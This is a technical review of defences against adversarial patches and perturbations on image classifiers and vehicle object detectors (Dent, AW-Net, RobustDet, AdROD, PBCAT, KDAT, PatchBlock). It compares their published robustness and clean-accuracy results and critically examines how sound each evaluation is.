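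| CIFAR-100 | AW-Net | 74.0% | 26.5% | 17.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AW-Net | 63.3% | 17.9% | 8.6% |

AW-Net gained two to four points of accuracy on clean images but lost about two under Auto-Attack, the strongest attack in the table. Its largest gain was against the fast gradient sign method, a much weaker attack. Under that attack, it scored 77.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the WideResNet.

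### Would these networks recognise a patch?

Neither team tested its network against patches. RobustDet's discriminator and AW-Net's router learned to recognise faint changes spread over the whole image, whereas a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. They might miss a patch, or they might detect it more easily than faint noise because its pattern is bold.

Even if the network recognised the patch, its weights for attacked images might not help the detector find a partly covered sign, because they too were trained on faint changes. Training on patches would be an obvious next step, but the result might then depend on the kinds of patch in the training images.

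### Dent: learning from each batch

Test-time adaptation goes further by training the network on the images it receives. The method was developed for natural changes in the input, such as fog or camera noise. The new images are unlabelled, so the training goal can't depend on labels.

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, turned this into a defence called Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

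H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Dent takes small steps that lower the entropy, so the network becomes more confident. Wang and colleagues reasoned that this moves predictions away from the boundary between classes, which the attack is trying to cross.

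Dent changes only a small share of the parameters. It recalculates the averages that batch normalisation uses and adjusts the scale and shift that follow. It can also blur the image, learning the amount of blur in the same way. It restores the original settings after each batch. A version called Dent+ learns a separate scale and shift for each image.

In the first results, on CIFAR-10, Dent raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under Auto-Attack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and Dent+ raised it to 82.3%. Other classifiers also improved, without much change in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues attributed the gains to Dent adapting after the attacker has finished the image.

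Ten steps of Dent's adaptation took about 26 times as much computing as running the fixed network. Dent also works on batches of images, typically 128 in these tests. When it recalculated the averages from fewer than ten images, its accuracy fell rapidly. A vehicle could batch successive frames or images from several cameras, but would have only a few at a time.

Lowering entropy also seems poorly suited to patches, because a successful patch often makes the network confident in the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues' sticker produced the label "toaster" with 99% confidence, which leaves little entropy to remove. A hiding patch might lower a stop sign's objectness score to 0.05. If Dent used that score as the probability of an object, the easiest way to reduce entropy would be to push the score closer to 0, which would hide the sign even better. A defence for detectors would probably need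 a different training goal.

Low entropy also guides *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025), which corrects the attacked image instead of the network.

### The attacker can optimise against the adjustment

When the image alone determines the weights, the network and its adjustment together form one fixed function:

F(x) = f(x; θ(x))

An attacker with a copy of the system can make a patch by replacing θ with θ(X′) in the earlier formula for P*. The search may be harder, but nothing in the formula is secret. AdROD-II also responds to the scene, but only to determine when its ensemble starts, and it sets the weights using secret random numbers.

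In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that run some form of optimisation on each incoming image. Two change the network's calculations and seven change the image before classification. The attacker knew the whole system except for the random numbers that three of the defences draw.

The table gives accuracy under faint attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives computing time relative to the same network without the defence.

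| What the defence does | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy re-measured | Same network, no defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the output of each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
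| Changes the image until altered copies give matching outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Changes the image in one step to look clean to a discriminator | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Changes the image in several steps to look clean to a discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Changes the image to restore its natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

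Every defence did worse than first reported. Five of them started with a network that was already robust. Four made it slightly worse, and the fifth did not improve it. The generative model gave the largest real gain, but several adversarially trained networks in the table scored far higher without extra computation.

A weak test made the defence that corrects each layer's output look more robust than it is. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under a fairly mild attack that ignored the corrections, and Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the test. When they included even a rough estimate of the corrections' effect in the attack, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a better search reduced it to 5.6%.

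The defence that raises confidence in the predicted label does not change the label, which is a more basic problem. It only made the attacker's gradients less useful, and an attack that used no confidence scores succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

Croce and colleagues did not test Dent, RobustDet or AW-Net, and most of the nine defences they did test work on the image, so their results are only indirect evidence about networks that change their weights. They recommend checking that an attack designed to beat the defence is stronger than an ordinary attack. If it is weaker, the attacker's search has probably failed, and the defence may look better than it is.

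AW-Net fails this check. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4% under an ordinary attack and 54.1% under the adaptive attack designed by Wei and colleagues. They took the similar results as a sign of robustness, but a stronger adaptive attack might well lower the accuracy further. Dong and colleagues recognised that an attacker could target RobustDet's discriminator, but they report no attack aimed at it alone.

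### A second test of Dent

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) re-tested Dent directly in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, applying Dent+ to seven adversarially trained classifiers. The classifiers scored between 39.7% and 58.0% under Auto-Attack without Dent+, and between 62.8% and 80.1% with it in the kind of test that Wang and colleagues had used. Under the most effective attack in the re-test, the classifiers with Dent+ scored between 39.1% and 59.3%. The largest gain over the scores without Dent+ was then 2.4 points, and one classifier lost 0.6.

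Attacks computed on the fixed network were nearly always as effective against Dent as more elaborate ones, provided they were designed to produce high confidence in the wrong label. The attacker therefore did not need to predict how Dent would adapt.

Wang and colleagues had also tried attacks computed on the fixed network, and Dent had resisted some of them. The results probably differ because some attacks make the network more confident in the wrong label than others do. Croce and colleagues point out that Auto-Attack does not increase the network's confidence after finding a wrong label, and that it returns the original image if it fails. A small adjustment to the network can easily undo an attack that succeeds by such a narrow margin, but a patch can succeed by a much wider one.

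Chen and colleagues also re-tested runtime masking and cleansing, a defence that retrains the network for each image on similar training examples. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier with this defence scored 77.9% under Auto-Attack but only 39.6% under an attack designed for the defence. The same classifier scored 44.3% without the defence.

Learning during use did help when Chen and colleagues retrained a classifier from scratch after the attacked images arrived, using fresh random numbers that the attacker did not know. Its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.1%. The attacker had optimised the images against ten imitation classifiers. A vehicle could not retrain a network between two frames, but the result suggests that the random numbers provided protection that Dent's predictable steps did not.

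### Incoming images can steer the network

A network that learns from its inputs gives an attacker another way to cause errors. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes an attack that places malicious images in the same batch as ordinary ones. The attacker can aim to make the network assign a chosen label to one important image, or to reduce its accuracy on all the ordinary images. In both cases, the misclassified images may be unaltered.

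Batch normalisation shows how this can happen. For each feature, the layer subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a value of 3 in an image of a stop sign and values of 1, 2 and 2 in the other three images. The average is 2, and the sign's value becomes +1.4. If a malicious image with a value of 10 replaces one of the images with a value of 2, the average rises to 4 and the sign's value becomes −0.3. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, so the feature would disappear even though the image of the sign has not changed.

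Wang and colleagues tested batches that mixed attacked and clean images but measured accuracy only on the attacked ones, so their test could not show whether an attacked image lowers accuracy on the clean images in its batch. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker who can choose the order in which images arrive, and so which images share a batch, can defeat Dent completely.

In a vehicle, the batch might contain frames from several cameras. A patch on a roadside poster seen by one camera could then affect how the network classifies an unpatched sign seen by another. The risk would last longer if the network kept its changes for later inputs, as runtime masking and cleansing does. Dent restores its settings after each batch, so the effect of a malicious image should end with that batch.

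Keeping the averages from training would remove the route in the stop-sign example, and it might lower accuracy only slightly. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained classifier scored 50.4% when Dent updated both the averages and the scale and shift, and 49.9% when it kept the averages fixed. Those scores come from the Auto-Attack test that overstated Dent's protection, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Each image would also need its own scale and shift, as in Dent+, because a shared adjustment still lets one image influence the rest.

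RobustDet and AW-Net avoid this problem between images because they stop learning before deployment and compute the weights for each image separately. But RobustDet uses one mix of kernels for the whole image, so a patch on a poster could still change the weights that the detector uses to look for an unpatched sign beside the poster.

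## How much protection has been measured?

Of the designs described so far, only AdROD has published tests against adversarial patches on camera-based object detectors. Wu and colleagues tested it on a private road with a printed patch, on recordings from a third party's vehicle, and on still images with patches pasted in digitally. In these tests, the attacker computed each patch on an undefended detector and did not try to get around the defence.

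### A printed patch on a stop sign

The team attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign and drove a vehicle carrying a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch worked better on the undefended YOLO detector at some distances than at others.

| Distance to the sign | ASR without a defence |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | No effect |
| 12–8 m | 0.78 |
| 8–4 m | 1.00 |
| 4–1 m | 0.46 |

The patch is weaker from far away because the camera cannot capture its pattern in enough detail. It is also weaker at very close range because the team rarely used such views when optimising it.

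AdROD-I, which runs ten generated detectors on every frame, had an average ASR of 0.025 over the approach. AdROD-II, which waits for a tracked object to vanish, averaged 0.058. The fair comparison is with the undefended average rather than the peak of 1.00. That average is about 0.56 if the four distance ranges count equally and the first counts as zero. By this rough estimate, AdROD-I prevented about 95% of the failures and AdROD-II about 90%.

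Part of the difference between the two modes comes from AdROD-II's waiting time. Its ASR was 0.033 when it started the ensemble after one missed frame, 0.058 after three and 0.079 after five. Wu and colleagues chose the three-frame wait using this outdoor test, so 0.058 may slightly overstate the protection, but none of the three settings performed badly.

A detector with adversarial training on patched stop signs performed about as well as AdROD. One trained on patched people did much worse.

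The team repeated the outdoor test with Faster R-CNN, and the ASR without a defence was 0.635. The next table shows the ASR for different numbers of generated detectors. For AdROD-II, the number is the maximum it may run.

| Generated detectors | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

AdROD-I did not improve with the extra detectors, while AdROD-II improved steadily. Wu and colleagues think AdROD-II did best with four because it uses tracking to decide where to look for the lost sign. But the gap between 0.071 and 0.090 is small and may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also do not state whether they recomputed the patch for Faster R-CNN. If they reused the patch made for YOLO, this was an easier test for the defence.

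All these outdoor results come from one patch design on one kind of sign. Consecutive frames from one approach to a sign also look much alike, so a few hundred frames are far weaker evidence than a few hundred separate approaches.

### Recordings from another vehicle

AdROD did less well on recordings from a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. The vehicle travelled at 20 km/h while its camera took ten frames per second. The camera's wide field of view made the sign smaller in the image. The team therefore optimised two new versions of the patch, one at 640 × 640 pixels and one at 1280 × 1280, and received the recordings afterwards.

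Wu and colleagues report rates but not the number of frames. The rates for the high-resolution patch match whole numbers of frames out of 29, and those for the low-resolution patch match whole numbers out of 32. These totals are inferred, and multiples such as 58 and 64 would fit equally well. Totals of 29 and 32 are plausible for a single approach, because at this speed the vehicle moves 0.56 metres between frames and covers about 16 metres in 29 frames.

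The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that would be reasonably compatible with each count.

| Patch | Defence | ASR | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | None | 0.759 | 22 of 29 | 0.58–0.88 |
| High resolution | AdROD-I | 0.310 | 9 of 29 | 0.17–0.49 |
| High resolution | AdROD-II | 0.345 | 10 of 29 | 0.20–0.53 |
| Low resolution | None | 0.719 | 23 of 32 | 0.55–0.84 |
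| Low resolution | AdROD-I | 0.219 | 7 of 32 | 0.11–0.39 |
| Low resolution | AdROD-II | 0.344 | 11 of 32 | 0.20–0.52 |

The intervals with and without the defence do not overlap, so AdROD very probably helped. The data cannot show which mode is better, since the two differ by one frame in one case and four in the other. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because they treat every frame as an independent trial and neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together.

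Even with AdROD, the attack succeeded on between a fifth and a third of the frames, roughly six to twelve times the outdoor averages. The sign's small size is a likely reason, because a detector may miss a small sign even with nothing attached. Wu and colleagues give no results for the sign without a patch, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures the patch caused.

### Pasted patches on signs, people, lights and cars

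The largest tests used still images with one attacked object in each. Images of stop signs (256) and people (426) came from COCO, and the team collected its own frames of traffic lights (505) and cars (218). These tests covered only AdROD-I because AdROD-II needs video.

The four attacks on stop signs were SysAdv, a smooth-textured version of SysAdv, and two older attacks, RP2 and FTE. The patches on people were rectangular or square. Those for traffic lights came in two sizes, "flush" and "wide", and those on cars had a fixed or free position.

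Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with several defences that leave the weights fixed:

- LGS smooths parts of the image where the brightness changes sharply.
- SAC uses a second network to find the patch and remove it.
- Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, which here means irregular, unpredictable texture.
- ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image.
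- Adversarial training, in this comparison, used patched stop signs only.

The table gives the ASR for each. JPEG compression, which the team also tested, made almost no difference.

| Object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Adversarial training | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 0.701 | 0.490 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.602 | 0.153 | 0.180 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 0.851 | 0.644 | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.187 | 0.218 |
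| Stop sign, SysAdv | 0.728 | 0.521 | 0.728 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.483 | 0.287 | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Person, rectangle | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.587 | 0.524 | 0.676 | 0.172 |
| Person, square | 0.587 | 0.298 | 0.124 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.646 | 0.088 |
| Traffic light, flush | 0.443 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.261 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 0.096 |
| Traffic light, wide | 0.729 | 0.351 | 0.131 | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
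| Car, fixed | 0.913 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.614 | 0.247 |
| Car, free | 0.868 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.504 | 0.288 |

AdROD-I cut the attack success rate by 59% to 85%. Although Wu and colleagues trained it without any patches, it had the lowest rate for people and cars and the second lowest for everything else.

The smallest proportional reduction, 59%, was against the smooth patch. This fits the earlier expectation that the shuffle would disturb smooth patches less, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

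The detector adversarially trained on stop signs did better than AdROD-I on all four stop-sign patches, though mostly by small margins. With 256 images, each rate has a standard error of around 0.02, so only the gap on the smooth patch (0.093 against 0.153) is distinguishable from chance. The same detector protected cars poorly, with rates of 0.614 and 0.504, and gave people almost no protection.

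This shows that training on one kind of object does not carry over well to others. Adversarial training may not be inferior in general, because a manufacturer could train on patched signs, people, lights and cars together. Wu and colleagues trained a separate detector on patched people, but do not report how well it resisted the patches on people in this test.

SAC beat AdROD-I on both traffic-light patches, with lower rates of 0.057 against 0.096 and 0.131 against 0.202. On stop signs, its rates matched the undefended detector's to three decimal places, so it probably failed to find the patches. Wu and colleagues ran SAC in its original configuration and explain that it was designed mainly for square, noisy patches.

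Retraining might have made SAC a much stronger competitor. When Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection of patches, its average precision for detecting people under one attack rose from 4.2 to 71.3 out of 100, even though the collection included none from that attack.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that covers the whole stop sign with a semi-transparent pattern. AdROD did better than every other defence, including adversarial training on stop signs, at opacities up to 0.3. Above that, the pattern obscured the sign so much that all the detectors struggled.

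### Do the ten detectors fail independently?

To find out which part of AdROD provides the protection, the team trained versions with and without its two sources of variety. They tested each version on stop signs with the SysAdv patch and kept every bounding box that any of the ten detectors predicted.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.728 |
| Undefended detector on shuffled images | 0.834 |
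| Ten detectors, neither source of variety | 0.705 |
| Ten detectors, varied weights only | 0.613 |
| Ten detectors, shuffling only | 0.498 |
| Ten detectors, both | 0.195 |

Ten detectors with no mechanism to make them differ were hardly better than one. Varying the weights alone cut the ASR by 13%, and shuffling alone cut it by 29%. If the two effects multiplied, using both would lower the ASR to about 0.43. The measured ASR was 0.195, less than half of that, so each seems to make the other more effective.

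The result is still well short of what ten independent detectors could achieve. Suppose that the patch defeats each detector with probability 0.728, and that a failure of one says nothing about the others. The probability that all ten fail is then

0.728¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

The measured rate is nearly five times higher, about what five independent detectors would give, since 0.728⁵ is 0.20. The generated detectors must therefore tend to fail on the same images.

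This calculation uses the failure rate of the undefended detector because Wu and colleagues do not report how often a single generated detector fails. If failures were independent, each generated detector would have to fail on about 85% of the images to produce the measured result. That seems unlikely for a patch computed on a different detector, although the shuffle makes the generated detectors less accurate. If each generated detector fails less often than the undefended one, their failures must be even more strongly correlated.

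Such a link could limit how much adding detectors helps. Suppose that every detector fails on the same 18% of images, and that on the other images each detector fails independently 67% of the time. Each detector then fails on 73% of all images, and all ten fail together on 19.5%, which matches both figures. Under these assumptions, adding more detectors could never bring the ASR below 18%.

Wu and colleagues found little further improvement beyond ten detectors. The model is only an illustration, but it suggests that a larger ensemble would not remove the remaining failures. In some of the difficult images, the sign may be small or mostly covered. In others, the patch may exploit features that all the versions inherit from the base detector. More varied detectors would help only with the second group.

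### Stronger fixed-weight defences

Stronger defences exist than the ones Wu and colleagues chose for comparison. In the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025, three newer defences did better than LGS, SAC and Jedi. The table gives average precision for detecting people under hiding attacks, where higher is better. The YOLOv5 column is the most relevant to AdROD, whose base detector is a small YOLOv5.

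| Defence | Average over 11 detectors | Lowest single result | YOLOv5 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 46.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 80.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 82.3 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 83.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 72.5 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 64.9 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 64.5 |

Wu and colleagues did not test AdROD against NutNet, PAD or NAPGuard, so its advantage over LGS, SAC and Jedi does not show that it beats the best fixed-weight defences. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a vehicle, but NutNet is among the faster defences in the benchmark.

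The benchmark also covers conditions missing from the AdROD tests. YOLOv3's average precision with NutNet fell from 87.4 to 82.1 when an image contained three patches instead of one. AdROD-I might lose more because its limit on uncertain predictions applies to the whole frame.

Natural-looking patches weakened the detectors less than other patches did, but most defences did little against them. For one such attack, average precision was 73.5 with or without SAC, and NutNet raised it only to 80.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to defences learning what typical patches look like. AdROD does not need to recognise a patch, so it may have an advantage here, but it has not been tested on these patches.

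A defence that scores well on digital images may not work well against printed patches. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels, producing 540 frames. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on these frames because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

### Better adversarial training

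*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weakness that Wu and colleagues found in adversarial training. It trains detectors on all 80 COCO object classes instead of one. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where pixel changes affect the detector's loss most. It also adds a faint perturbation to the whole image.

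Training with plain square patches alone did not protect Faster R-CNN against the patch attack by Thys and colleagues. Average precision for people was 35.4, slightly below the 37.3 of the undefended detector. Adding the faint perturbation raised it to 72.8, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6.

The next table compares PBCAT with the best earlier adversarial training method in the study. The clothing attacks cover most of a person's body with a printed pattern.

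| Attack on people | No defence | Earlier adversarial training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Clothing with a repeating pattern | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Clothing with a camouflage pattern | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

In these tests the attacker had access to the defended detector and optimised the pattern directly against it, which is much harder to withstand than the AdROD attacks described above. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to the AdROD attacks, using patches computed on the undefended Faster R-CNN. In that test, PBCAT raised average precision from 31.7 to 90.9 for one kind of patch and from 54.4 to 86.3 for another.

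The benefit varied between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, PBCAT raised average precision under the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0, though it helped far more against the clothing. The team did not test any YOLO detector, because the method needs an adversarially trained feature extractor and none was available for YOLO. Most of the tests concerned people, but the protection is not limited to them. Across all COCO classes, average precision under a digital patch attack rose from 18.4 to 37.8. There are no separate results for stop signs.

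*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the training needed by fine-tuning an existing detector. A fixed copy of the detector, the teacher, processes clean images. A second copy, the student, processes the same images with patches added and is trained to match the teacher's outputs. For COCO, this took only 200 clean images, each with several patched versions.

Fine-tuning with one kind of patch gave some protection against others. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's mAP under the attack by Brown and colleagues rose from 16.4 to 31.6, although the student had not been trained on that attack. Gains were larger on photographs of people. Average precision under three natural-looking patches not used in training was between 39.7 and 64.8 before fine-tuning and between 86.4 and 92.4 after.

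KDAT also raised mAP from 56.8 to 78.8 on photographs of shop products with real printed patches. The test set had only 30 attacked photographs, and the team set aside a third of the test images for choosing settings, which would leave about 20.

The protection depends heavily on the attacker using an old patch. When the team attacked the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN directly, successful attacks needed an average of 351 optimisation steps, compared with 325 for the original detector. This 8% increase would do little to deter an attacker who can get a copy of the network.

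### A patch filter on Jetson boards

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) is a filter designed for small computers like those on which the AdROD team measured speed. It divides the image into overlapping squares and measures how strongly the pixels in each square depend on those in neighbouring squares. Squares with unusual values probably contain a patch. The filter keeps only the main patterns in those squares, which removes much of the detail that fools the detector.

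The researchers tested PatchBlock on photographs of people, using a YOLOv4 detector and the patch by Thys and colleagues. On one set of photographs, the score fell from 100% to 14.3% under attack and recovered to 92.9% with PatchBlock. On another set, it fell to 17.1% and recovered to 100%. The researchers label the scores under attack "accuracy" and the recovered scores "average precision", so the two may not measure quite the same thing.

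The samples may also have been very small. The percentages for the first set would fit 2 and 13 people out of 14, and the 17.1% for the second would fit 7 out of 41. These counts are again inferred, and multiples of them would fit too. If the first sample had 14 people, the 95% interval for the recovered score would be about 69% to 99%.

PatchBlock's scores were the same on a laptop, a Jetson Orin and the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. It took 0.78 seconds per image on the Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Nano. PatchBlock runs on the main processor and the detector on the graphics processor, so the two can work on different images at once. Each image still reaches the detector late, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 11 metres in 0.78 seconds.

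### Why these results do not give a ranking

The tests differ in almost everything that affects the score.

| Defence | Detectors | Main targets | Patch computed on | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdROD | YOLOv5-small, Faster R-CNN | Signs, people, lights, cars | Undefended detector | ASR |
| NutNet, PAD, NAPGuard | 11 detectors | People | Undefended detector | Average precision |
| PBCAT | Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DN-DETR | People | Mostly the defended detector | Average precision |
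| KDAT | Faster R-CNN, DETR | COCO objects, people, shop products | Mostly the undefended detector | mAP |
| PatchBlock | YOLOv4 | People | Undefended detector | Mixed |

Attack success rate (ASR) cannot be converted into average precision, which also depends on false alarms. The results also depend on which images were tested. For COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues kept only patched images that had fooled the undefended detector, whereas many of the patches in the AdROD tests had failed even without a defence.

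Several of the studies include SAC, but its performance varies too much for it to serve as a baseline for comparing the other defences across studies. In the AdROD tests alone, SAC was the best defence on traffic lights but had no effect on stop signs.

To rank AdROD, NutNet and a detector trained as in PBCAT fairly, someone would have to run all three on the same images with the same patches. NutNet would be the easiest to add, since Zheng and colleagues have already run it on YOLOv5 and published their patches and code.

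All the AdROD results above come from the team that designed it. The vehicle challenge used outside recordings, but Wu and colleagues made the patches and reported the results. None of the four studies of fixed-weight defences tested AdROD, and three appeared the year before it, so they do not independently replicate its results.

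## What happens to accuracy on clean images?

A vehicle spends nearly all its time in scenes without a patch, so even a small loss of clean accuracy affects far more frames than an attack does. AdROD can lose clean accuracy in three ways. Its updates alter weights that training had fitted to the task. The pixel shuffle scrambles fine detail that helps a detector identify objects. If the system accepts a box from any of its ten detectors, it also accepts every detector's false alarms.

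### What each change costs

Wu and colleagues measured mAP50 on COCO photographs for the same versions of AdROD that they tested against the SysAdv patch. The ten-detector versions used affirmative fusion, which keeps every box that any detector outputs.

| Version | ASR | mAP50 | Change in mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.728 | 0.562 | – |
| Undefended detector on shuffled images | 0.834 | 0.132 | −43.0 points |
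| Ten detectors, neither source of variety | 0.705 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Ten detectors, varied weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 | −1.8 points |
| Ten detectors, shuffling only | 0.498 | 0.476 | −8.6 points |
| Ten detectors, both | 0.195 | 0.424 | −13.8 points |

Shuffling raises the undefended detector's attack success rate because a missed sign counts as a successful attack whether the patch or the shuffle caused the miss. Training the hypernetwork to match the weights to the shuffle recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy, raising mAP50 from 0.132 to 0.476. This comparison is rough because the 0.132 comes from one detector and the 0.476 from ten.

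Varying the weights reduced clean accuracy much less than shuffling did. Together, the two changes reduced it by 13.8 points, more than the 10.4-point sum of their separate reductions.

Ten detectors with neither source of variety scored the same as one. They were probably so similar that they reported the same false boxes in the same places, and non-maximum suppression removed the duplicates. False alarms accumulate only when the detectors differ. The losses in the last three rows therefore include false alarms added up by the fusion, and may also reflect lower accuracy in each detector. Wu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a single generated detector, which would separate the two effects.

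### How false positives accumulate

A false positive is a box that matches no real object. Suppose that a red poster looks enough like a stop sign to pass the confidence threshold in any one detector with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of K detectors reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^K

With q = 0.1 and ten detectors, this is 65%, compared with 10% for a single detector.

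Casado-García and Heras measured the effect in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* (2020), the paper from which Wu and colleagues took affirmative fusion. They trained a YOLO detector to find stomata, the pores on plant leaves, in microscope images. They then ran it on altered copies of each image, using nine changes of colour or orientation, and combined the results under three rules.

| Rule | Pores found | False positives | Pores missed | mAP |
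|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 16,600 | 2,341 | 1,239 | 0.84 |
| Affirmative (any copy) | 17,003 | 3,600 | 836 | 0.80 |
| Consensus (most copies) | 16,509 | 1,551 | 1,330 | 0.84 |
| Unanimous (all copies) | 12,272 | 589 | 5,567 | 0.61 |

Affirmative fusion found 403 more pores but added 1,259 false positives, about three for each extra pore. Consensus fusion gave a better balance on these clean images, but it would suit AdROD poorly because a patch may hide a sign from most of the detectors.

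Affirmative fusion can also raise accuracy. When Casado-García and Heras combined five different detectors on PASCAL VOC, mAP rose to 0.77, from 0.69 for the best single detector. Those detectors produced few false positives and missed different objects. AdROD is more like the leaf example, since its detectors are variants of one network that receive altered copies of one image.

mAP can also understate the problem, because a false positive lowers it only by outranking correct boxes. The worked example in the first section had four stop signs and an average precision of 0.69. An extra false box with a confidence of 0.35 would leave that score unchanged, because every correct box ranks above it. An extra false box at 0.92 would lower the score to 0.57. A car that responds to every box above 0.3 would respond to both.

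### How AdROD-I recovers most of the loss

AdROD-I's fusion rules raise mAP50 from 0.424 to 0.541, recovering 85% of the loss. The ASR against the SysAdv patch remains at 0.195, so the stricter rules did not measurably reduce protection in that test. Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison for patches they did not use to choose the rules.

The rules accept low-confidence boxes only where the detectors disagree most, and then add the base detector's results. Disagreement helps distinguish a patched sign from something that only looks like a sign, because a patch exploits particular weights. A version whose weights have moved further from the base may still partly recognise the patched sign, while another version misses it. A poster that resembles a sign doesn't rely on particular weights, so its score should vary less between versions.

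This seems to conflict with the way false positives accumulate. Adding detectors adds false alarms only if their scores for the same poster vary, but near the threshold a small variation is enough. Suppose nine detectors give the poster a confidence between 0.25 and 0.29 and the tenth gives it 0.31. Affirmative fusion keeps the box, whereas AdROD-I would usually discard it because the scores hardly differ. AdROD-I might keep a false alarm with a high score in one detector and low scores in the others, because it would look like an attacked sign.

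Earlier work on ordinary images gives the idea limited support. In *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection*, Roza et al. (2020) found that estimated variance predicted detection quality better than confidence did, but merging boxes by variance was not significantly better than merging them by confidence. AdROD uses variance more narrowly, to pick out objects that may be under attack.

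Wu and colleagues do not report how much of the recovery comes from the disagreement rule and how much from adding the base detector's results. In Hyper3Def, the LiDAR defence, the original detector's boxes restored nearly all the lost accuracy. When Xu and colleagues compared boxes as seen from above, the generated ensemble located cars almost as well as the original detector, with average precision of 88.9% against 89.9%. The ten-point gap appeared only in the stricter test of full three-dimensional boxes.

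The same correction also raised the clean average precision of a fixed network, a detector adversarially trained on all three LiDAR attacks, from 76.1% to 83.0%. Similarly, some of the accuracy that AdROD-I recovers may come simply from keeping an ordinary detector in the system, which other defences could do too.

### Five settings that trade accuracy for protection

Wu and colleagues varied five settings. They judged protection on patched stop signs and accuracy on clean COCO images.

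| Setting | Value chosen | Effect of a higher value on protection | Effect of a higher value on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the weight updates, r | 4 | Weaker | Better up to 32; training is unstable at 64 |
| Weight of the similarity penalty, β | 1 | Stronger, with no further gain from about 2.5 | Much worse |
| Width of the shuffled blocks, P | 4 pixels | Stronger | Worse |
| Number of detectors, K | 10 | Stronger, with little gain beyond 10 | Slightly worse |
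| Uncertainty quota, Q (anchors kept for disagreement) | 10 | Stronger | Slightly worse |

Rank is the only setting for which a higher value improves accuracy and weakens protection. At rank 1, mAP was very poor, perhaps because such a simple update cannot correct its own side effects. A higher rank allows more complex updates, which makes it easier for the hypernetwork to keep each detector accurate. The resulting detectors may also behave more like the base detector, which would help a patch transfer, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

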